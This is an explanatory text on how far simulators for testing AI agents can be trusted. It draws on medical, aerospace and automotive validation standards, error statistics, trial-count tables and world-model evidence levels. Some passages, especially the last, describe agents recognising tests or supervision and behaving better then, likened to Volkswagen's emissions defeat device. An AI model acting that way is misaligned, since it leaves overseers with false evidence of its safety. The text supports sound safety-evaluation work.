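Every rule for passing or failing an agent in a simulator is valid only if the simulator is close enough to reality. Engineers who simulate medical devices, spacecraft and cars have written standards for judging this, and none of those standards requires the same accuracy of every simulator.

### Evidence in proportion to risk

ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, covers computer models of medical devices. The user first states the question the model will help answer, then rates how much the decision depends on the model rather than on other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher these ratings, the more validation the model needs.

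The same simulated customer can therefore be good enough for one decision and not for another. A developer might use it to choose which of ten drafts of an agent to try out under supervision, where a mistake would do little harm and staff would soon notice it. If the developer uses the simulated customer as the only evidence for letting an agent issue refunds unsupervised, both ratings are much higher.

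The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach. Its *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends a risk-based framework for models built on physics or known mechanisms. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, the guidance does not apply to standalone machine-learning models. It would therefore not cover a language model playing a patient.

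NASA's standard, NASA-STD-7009, also considers a model's influence and the consequences of error. It then scores the model from 0 to 4 on several factors, including the quality of the input data and how well the analysts know what the results are sensitive to. NASA wrote the standard after losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that flight, engineers used a model called Crater to assess the damage from a piece of foam. The accident investigators estimated that the foam had about 400 times the volume of the debris used to validate the model.

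Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule for combining different kinds of evidence about a test environment. Under such a rule, excellent realism can't make up for having validated the simulator in the wrong conditions, a gap that a good average score could hide.

### European rules for virtual test drives

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) makes similar principles legally binding for fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must give the approval authority a "simulation handbook". Simulation tools need a full assessment if their errors could hurt people and their results strongly influence the driving system. Some tools need none, and the assessor decides about those in between.

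The handbook has to cover most of the steps in the earlier theory sections:

1. State what the simulator is for, what it assumes and where its limits are.
2. Search widely for combinations of inputs that make it behave unrealistically.
3. Use sensitivity analysis to find the settings that matter most.
4. Compare its output with real measurements.
5. Estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the settings and the structure of the model, and calculate how much uncertainty they cause in the results.
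6. Add safety margins that reflect that uncertainty.

To validate a model's structure, the regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches where possible. Swapping the language model behind a simulated customer partly does this, though models with similar training may share defects.

The rules leave the manufacturer a lot of freedom. Changing the settings slightly is enough to count as a sensitivity analysis, so a manufacturer could change one at a time from a default. In the eight-simulator example, that method missed both simulators in which the agent failed. The manufacturer also proposes how closely the simulator must match reality, and the regulation sets no minimum. The authority may run physical tests to check, but doesn't have to. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left these requirements unchanged when it added rules for automated valet parking.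 It requires the authority to set the pass and fail criteria for the valet-parking tests themselves, which is a better arrangement.

The 2022 regulation is stronger on what happens after approval. Manufacturers must report safety-critical events without delay. Each year they must show that the vehicle's record on the road is consistent with the safety assessed before it went on sale, which lets the authority check whether the original verdict was right.

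The United Nations has agreed rules for a wider group of countries, but as of early December 2026 the binding version is not in force. A UN forum approved it in June, when UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to draft Regulation No. 185, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. It fails if more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. That is unlikely, since CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 members voted in June, all in favour.

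A parallel text covers countries outside that agreement, including the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's blog post, describes this text as a template that each country can choose to adopt. Both texts require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Simulation supplies only part of that evidence, alongside track and road tests.

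### Calculating the simulator's error

The European regulation requires a comparison with reality but leaves the method to the manufacturer. Another ASME standard, V&V 20, provides one. Engineers wrote it for models of fluid flow and heat transfer, but the arithmetic also works for an unsafe-action rate. If *S* is the simulated result and *D* is the real measurement, the comparison error is

*E* = *S* − *D*

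and its uncertainty is

*u* = √(*u*²_num + *u*²_input + *u*²_D)

The three terms are the uncertainties from the simulator's calculations, its inputs and the real measurement. The simulator's own error lies between *E* − *u* and *E* + *u*.

Suppose an agent is unsafe in 24 of 600 simulated runs (4%) and 28 of 400 real ones (7%). The comparison error, the simulated rate minus the real rate, is −3 percentage points. The standard uncertainty due to chance is 0.8 points for the simulated rate and 1.3 points for the real rate, which combine to 1.5 points. If the settings add no further uncertainty, the simulator's error is between −4.5 and −1.5 points. Correcting the simulated 4% for this error gives a real rate between 5.5% and 8.5%. If the limit is 5%, the agent's pass in the simulator is not valid, because the whole corrected range is above the limit.

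Whether the agent fails is less certain. An interval of one standard uncertainty on each side of the estimate covers the true rate only about 68% of the time. Doubling the width raises the coverage to about 95% and gives a range of 4% to 10%. The limit is inside that range, so the result would be inconclusive.

A large uncertainty can also make a bad simulator look acceptable. In the eight-simulator example, the choice of settings alone gave the rate a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Including that variation here would raise *u* from 1.5 to 3.0, and even the narrower interval would then include zero error. The simulator would appear consistent with reality only because the tester knew so little about the settings. A tester should therefore decide in advance how small both *u* and *E* have to be.

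The calculation is most useful for the next version of the agent, which may have no real runs yet. If that version is unsafe in 2% of simulated runs and the simulator's error is the same as before, the agent's real rate is between 3.5% and 6.5%. It would need a simulated rate of 0.5% or lower to pass. But the error may not be the same, since it varied widely between programs in Hickok's robot tests.

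### How many real trials

A tester may want to know how often a simulated pass turns into a real failure. The direct way to find out is to choose passed cases at random and run them in reality. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound *r* on the false clearance rate satisfies

(1 − *r*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

If 59 independent trials produce no failures, the upper bound *r* on the failure rate is 5% at 95% confidence. With 299 trials, it is 1%. If a failure occurs, reaching the same bound takes more trials.

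| Bound on the false clearance rate | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The tester has to pick a column before starting, because extending the test after a failure gives the simulator a second chance to succeed.

The numbers are also valid only if the trials are independent, and real trials often aren't. Suppose six customers each hold ten conversations with the agent, giving 60 trials. If the results for the same customer have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 trials contain about as much information as 11 independent ones. With no failures, the bound is then 24% instead of 5%. If each customer's conversations always ended the same way, the 60 trials would count as only six, and the bound would be 39%. Recruiting 60 customers for one conversation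 each would be much more informative.

All of this applies to individual cases. To show that the simulator reliably gives the right verdict on whole agents, the tester would have to take 59 agents that passed in simulation, measure each one's real unsafe-action rate with hundreds of runs, and find every rate below the limit. Nothing close to this exists. The Veo comparison covered eight versions of one robot program. Even if all eight had passed both in simulation and in reality, the false clearance rate for such programs could still have been as high as 31%.

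### Quantile curves for black-box simulators

A simulator may be accurate in most situations and badly wrong in a few, which an average error doesn't show. Iyengar, Lin and Wang (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, estimate the whole distribution of errors across situations. Their method needs only the simulator's outputs, so it works for a language model whose internal workings the tester can't inspect:

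1. Collect real and simulated results for many situations.
2. For each situation, calculate a range that has at least a 50% chance of containing the true real value.
3. Find the largest gap between the simulated result and any value in that range.
4. Sort these gaps from smallest to largest. The resulting curve shows, for example, the gap that 95% of situations stay within.

The method uses the largest plausible gap to account for the small number of real observations in each situation. If an agent is unsafe in 3% of simulated runs and in 6 of 100 real runs of the same kind of task, the observed gap is 3 percentage points. But the real rate could plausibly be as high as about 10.8%, so the method records a gap of 7.8 points.

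The curve can then be used for a new situation that has only simulated results. If *V* is the curve and *m* is the number of situations used to build it, the guarantee is

P(gap in a new situation ≤ *V*(1 − *α*/2)) ≥ 1 − *α* − *ε*/√*m*

Here *α* is the share of new situations that the tester is willing to miss, and *ε* is a correction for having seen only *m* situations. To cover 90% of new situations, the tester sets *α* to 0.1 and reads the curve at 95%. If the gap there is 4 percentage points and the simulator gives a rate of 2%, the real rate should be no higher than 6%.

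The correction is large unless there are many situations. Iyengar and colleagues tested the method on 235 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, with four language models standing in for the people surveyed. Putting 235 into their formula, with 95% confidence, reduces the guaranteed coverage from 90% to about 66%. With 30 situations the formula guarantees nothing, and with 10,000 it guarantees about 87%. The actual coverage is probably higher, since they describe their bounds as often conservative for small samples.

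All four models came closer to people's answers than random guessing did on more than 70% of the questions, but they missed badly on some of the rest, and those misses matter most for safety. The method doesn't yet cover simulations in which each step depends on earlier ones, so a tester would have to reduce each kind of conversation to a single number, such as its unsafe-action rate. The method also assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the old ones.

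### A ladder for world models

World models need an additional check because they learn from recordings. A driving model trained on ordinary human driving has learned from few examples of a car swerving towards a pavement. A dangerous control program may make the car do this, and the model then has to predict the result with almost no relevant data. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, July 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for such models. A model has to meet each level before it can move to the next.

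| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stable. |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different results. |
| L2 | The reactions match reality within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and the simulator refuses inputs outside those conditions. |
| L3 | When something goes wrong, the tester can tell whether the simulator or the agent caused it. |
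| L4 | Results in the simulator correlate with real results within the stated conditions. |

The team measured L0, L1 and part of L2 for two driving models, Vista and Epona. They gave each model 400 commands, such as to turn or speed up, and used a separate program to work out from the video what the simulated car had done.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
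| Carried out the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before the average error exceeded half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video looked more realistic than Epona's, but it more often showed a different manoeuvre from the one commanded. A developer who chose between them by appearance would therefore have picked the less accurate simulator. Even Epona got nearly half of the manoeuvres wrong, which is far too many to judge whether an agent is safe.

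Two models are too few to establish how often appearance and accuracy diverge. The comparison also wasn't fully even, because the team generated Epona's videos but took Vista's from an earlier benchmark. Even so, the gap in following commands is far larger than the measuring program's typical error of 0.77 metres. Neither model fully reached L2, and nobody has yet tested whether the five levels are in the right order or are sufficient together.

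L4 is too weak for deciding whether an agent meets a fixed limit, because a simulator's results can correlate perfectly with real ones and still get every rate wrong. For that decision, a tester should also require a small error, measured as in the ASME comparison.

The lower levels are also useful for checking simulated customers. The simulated customer that was equally satisfied with a finished logo and a text prompt for making one would fail at L1.

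### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can verify or validate numerical models of natural systems, in the sense of establishing that they are true. Their examples came from the earth sciences, where governments were using groundwater models to judge sites for nuclear waste. Natural systems are open, so influences the model omits can always affect the result. A match with observations doesn't prove the model right either, because a different model might have matched just as well, or two errors might have cancelled out. Observations can only confirm a model to some degree.

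The argument applies to agent tests. Suppose the simulated customers are too patient, which makes the agent look safer, and the simulated tools break too often, which makes it look less safe. These errors could cancel out, so that the simulated rate of unsafe behavior matches the real one. If the company then made its real tools more reliable and the tester updated the simulator to match, only the error in the customers would remain, and the simulator would start to understate the danger.

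The usual reply is that engineers don't need a true model. Sargent and the US Department of Defense define validation as sufficient accuracy for a stated use, so a false model can still be valid. A simulator of refund conversations can be adequate without explaining why customers lose patience, as long as it gives the right unsafe-action rate, within a stated margin, for this company's customers over the next few months, which real trials can test.

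This reply succeeds when the conditions of use resemble those of the trials, but is much weaker when they differ, as they did for Crater. Such differences are common with agents, because people find new uses for them and attackers look for untested situations. A validation should therefore come with an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it earlier, such as a new tool or a new group of users.

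### Failures that nobody can rehearse

Some failures are too harmful to cause deliberately just to check a simulator. For example, nobody will let an agent try to shut down a real power grid to find out whether a simulated one was realistic. Waiting for such failures to happen on their own doesn't work either. Showing with 95% confidence that a disaster occurs in fewer than one in a million runs takes about three million real runs without one, and a disaster could happen during those runs.

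Testers can still get some evidence by breaking the disaster into steps. Suppose an agent could empty a company's account only if it attempted the transfer, a permission check let it through and the bank's monitoring missed it. The company can test the last two steps with small, real transfers between its own accounts. If a safeguard stops all 299 independent attempts, the company can be 95% confident that the safeguard fails at most 1% of the time. If both safeguards pass this test, it can be about 90% confident that the 1% limit holds for both. Within that limit, both would fail together at most once in 10,000 attempts if they fail independently. If one stolen password could disable both, the figure could be as high as one in 100.

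Testers can also get evidence from milder versions of the failure. The dummy pedestrian and the scissors on the laptop both let testers check a dangerous simulated result on real equipment. Near misses also help, and the European rules require manufacturers to report events such as emergency manoeuvres that prevented a collision. With both kinds of evidence, the tester has to assume that the severe case works like the mild one, but an agent that respects a limit on a €10 transfer may not respect it when the task depends on moving €10 million.

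Simulated tests give stronger evidence of danger than of safety. If an agent shuts down a simulated power grid, the developer has a specific danger to investigate, even if the simulation is crude. If it doesn't, the agent may be safe, the simulation may have lacked the conditions that trigger the behaviour, or the agent may have recognised the test.

When better validation is impossible, the developer can try to lower either of the two ratings in V&V 40. One option is to reduce the harm a wrong verdict would cause, for instance by capping the size of transfers or keeping the agent off critical systems. The other is to make the decision depend less on the simulator by requiring a person to approve each dangerous action. If neither is practical, a simulated pass is not enough to justify release.

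### Which requirements fit language-model agents

Most of the planning requirements apply directly to testing AI agents. Testers can state the simulator's purpose, match the evidence to the risk, vary the settings and add a margin for uncertainty. The requirements that depend on a stable, passive system are harder to meet.

| Requirement | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Keep every version of the simulator used for approval | Only if the tester can store the language model |
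| Be able to repeat a random run exactly | Partly. A saved record shows what happened, but a small change can redirect the whole conversation. |
| State the conditions that the simulator covers | Partly. A refund agent has a clear domain, but a general assistant doesn't. |
| Use independent trials | Only with deliberate precautions |
| Test a system that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested | No |

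The European regulation requires manufacturers to store any version of a simulator that produced data for certification. A tester who rents a language model over the internet can't do this, because the provider may change or withdraw the model. If the provider updated it every month, Sargent's rule of revalidating after any change would require 299 real trials each time, or 3,588 a year. An open-weight model avoids this problem because the tester can download and keep it. It may play customers less well than the newest rented model, but when people will rely on a verdict for months, a known and stable error is usually better than a smaller one that can change without notice.

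Keeping runs independent takes more care with agents than with cars, because one run can influence the next, as in AISI's incident. Testers can give each run new accounts and a fresh copy of the environment, but they can't reset a real website or a customer who has learned how to get around the agent. In those cases, they should count each customer or website as one trial, however many conversations it involves.

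The last requirement in the table has gone unmet in car testing too. In 2015, US regulators exposed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel engines to recognise laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them. European regulators now also measure emissions on the road. Investigators could look for the deception in Volkswagen's software because engineers had written it there, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no line of code responsible. Real trials don't fully solve this, since an agent may also notice that people are supervising it. The closest available substitute for Europe's road tests is monitoring ordinary use after release, but by then any agent wrongly cleared as safe has already reached the public.
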